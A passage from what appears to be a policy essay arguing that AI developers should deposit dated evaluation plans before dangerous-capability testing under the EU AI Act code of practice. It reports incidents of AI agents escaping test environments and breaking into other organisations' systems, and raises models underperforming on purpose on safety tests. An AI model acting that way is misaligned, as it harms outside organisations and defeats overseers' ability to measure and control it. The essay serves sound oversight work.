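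How much elicitation effort is enough depends on the attacker, and each company writes its own attack scenarios. For theft of a model's weights, the code defines outside groups as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It doesn't apply this definition to elicitation. If companies had to match that budget in their hacking tests, a low token cap would be hard to defend, since €1 million would pay for around 100,000 attempts at $10 each, the cost AISI reported for its longest runs.

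The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about elicitation with the code's requirements. It records practices such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and results for five attempts per question in tests on weapons. Without the developers' evaluation plans, nobody could check whether a company had decided on five attempts before it saw the results for a single attempt.

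Companies must also have independent outside evaluators test the model. These evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or managerially. They should have adequate access, information and time, and the code gives 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside teams had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper proposes giving evaluators more information, including the company's internal results and methods, partly so that developers cannot select their best runs.

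An outside evaluator with that access would be well placed to hold the company's plan and compare it with the report, but the code doesn't give evaluators this task. It requires them to run their own evaluations, which produce a second score but don't show how the company arrived at its own.

A company may go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is that it searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call of 20 business days. The second is that the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has already gone through the process. To show this, the company runs quick benchmarks, and the new model's scores must all be equal to or lower than the old one's, apart from a negligible margin and minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Low scores therefore save the company work here too, yet the code doesn't require it to name the benchmarks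 before running them. The company could close this gap with little effort by writing a dated list of the benchmarks beforehand.

### What the Commission has done since August

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for its own tests, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks with companies and may use the stronger powers when talks are not enough.

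Within weeks, the Commission used its power to demand information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. In November, Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reported an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said every company had replied.

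On November 6, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, which had occurred in Europe and how the companies had changed their practices. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing and that formal investigations were possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). As of mid-October, there had been no finding of a breach and no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

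None of the questions reported so far concerns whether a company set its pass criteria before testing. To find out, the AI Office could request the dated plan for an evaluation, every later version and a list of all runs. According to Mondaq, a request must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. But a company that never wrote a plan has none to hand over, and by then it is too late to require one before testing.

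The AI Act may also limit a deposit rule. It generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers dispute whether it covers the summer's incidents at all. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase unless a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If so, the AI Office could demand a plan once the model is on the market but might not be able to require it before the tests. The company would then need someone else to time-stamp the plan before testing. Companies could still promise an early deposit in a revised code. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter recommended reviewing it regularly, such as every two years, in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A first review on that schedule would fall in mid-2027.

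The AI Office would also need staff to read the plans. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, that the office's projected staffing looks inadequate. It also cites a recommendation of at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Comparing plans with reports would occupy only a small part of that staff. The drafters assumed that the strictest duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies. If 15 companies each released four models a year, with 30 evaluations per model, the office would have 1,800 comparisons to make each year. COMPare spent one to seven hours on each clinical trial, and at that rate the work would occupy one to eight full-time staff. AI evaluations may well take longer to compare than trials, but the staffing needed does not look prohibitive.

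### Auditors and embedded evaluators in the United States

In the United States, a private auditor might compare the plan with the report. An audit law such as Illinois SB 315 could require a company to have an auditor, and a registry like California's of 2026 could help identify who is qualified. But the auditor would also need a plan that someone outside the company dated before the tests. Without one, the auditor could check the final report against the raw data, as a GLP quality assurance unit does, but not against the original method.

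The same gap could arise under the White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so a company that withheld its plans from the auditor would face embarrassment at most.

Embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within the company, would be better placed than any regulator or visiting auditor to compare plan and report. They could receive the plan on the day the company signs it, watch the runs as they happen and notice any run left out of the report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic has promised to host them, and OpenAI has pledged to do the same.

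For the promise to be useful, the evaluator would need access to the computing records, the right to see a plan before testing starts, and permission to publish a disagreement. METR did not fully have that permission when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What reporting standards ask about earlier plans

Reporting standards could at least tell readers whether a plan existed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist, developed with 23 experts, for reports on tests of chemical and biological abilities. Under one item, a report should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. Under another, it should give conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong and state whether the company preregistered them. As the second item is worded, a company could satisfy it while admitting that it had not preregistered the conditions. Even this admission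 would be useful, because readers could then treat the conditions with suspicion.

Other items cover the exact model version, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs and the results under alternative conditions. Together they would give readers much of what they need to compare a report with a plan. McCaslin and colleagues also show why changes to a published test need documentation. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test on laboratory procedures, into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. OpenAI explained the change, but its explanation doesn't make clear whether it had already seen the multiple-choice scores. Gringras found that such a change of format can move scores considerably.

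*Evaluation Cards* includes "development and design preregistration" in its reporting framework. But its online tool, which collects about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, leaves out commitments made before a run, on the grounds that separate preregistration systems document them. This is practical, since the tool draws on published material and few evaluators publish plans, but a reader who looks up a score there will not normally learn whether a plan preceded it.

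The tool's findings suggest that the published record lacks more than plans. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric, it omits at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in about half of cases. A plan that specified the settings would show whether such a difference came from a late change or had been there from the start.

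### Who may read a plan that could help an attacker

The main objection to publishing plans is that they could help people who want to cause harm. A plan for a biological weapons test might describe which steps novices find hardest. A plan for a hacking test might include a working attack. Published tasks can also end up in training data, which exposes the next model to the answers. A model trained on the plan could also learn what a safety test looks like and which score to stay under, which would matter if models ever underperform on purpose.

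These are good reasons to keep the tasks, the answers and some of the prompts secret. They hardly apply to the number of attempts, the token budget, the rules for excluding a run or the 20% threshold. Disclosing that a test allows ten attempts per task, for example, reveals nothing dangerous. These are also the parts of the plan that testers can most easily change after seeing a score. A developer could publish the plan with the hazardous parts redacted and deposit the full text confidentially.

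McCaslin and colleagues recommend something similar for reports. The company leaves out sensitive details, gives them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. For a plan, the third party could confirm the deposit date, count the amendments and deviations, and state whether any of them changed the verdict. The statement would be only a few lines long and reveal nothing about the tasks.

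The AI Office could be the depositary. EU law already requires it to protect confidential information, and it receives unredacted frameworks and reports. Companies might still object that a collection of every developer's weapons-related tests would attract spies. Charnock and colleagues describe safeguards from other industries, including document rooms on the company's premises, temporary accounts, and logs of who opened which file. The AI Office could keep only a hash of each plan and send an inspector to read the text where it is stored. This would protect the contents better than a central archive, but inspectors would read fewer plans if they had to travel for each one.

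Another weakness of a confidential deposit is that, as with registered plans in medicine and psychology, the official readers may not compare the plan with the report. The AI Office may be more diligent than journal editors, but the code doesn't require it to make the comparison or to publish what it finds. Under the code, companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, with high-level descriptions of the results, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk.

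The company could let outsiders compare the plan with the report by publishing the redacted plan and its log alongside the Model Report, when it is too late for anyone to use them to influence the result. It could release the tasks once it had replaced them with harder ones, as long as they contained nothing that would still help an attacker. Biological tasks may never be safe to release, and the public would then have to rely on the depositary's statement. Most hacking tasks might be safe to release within a year or two, after software makers had fixed the flaws that the tasks exploited.
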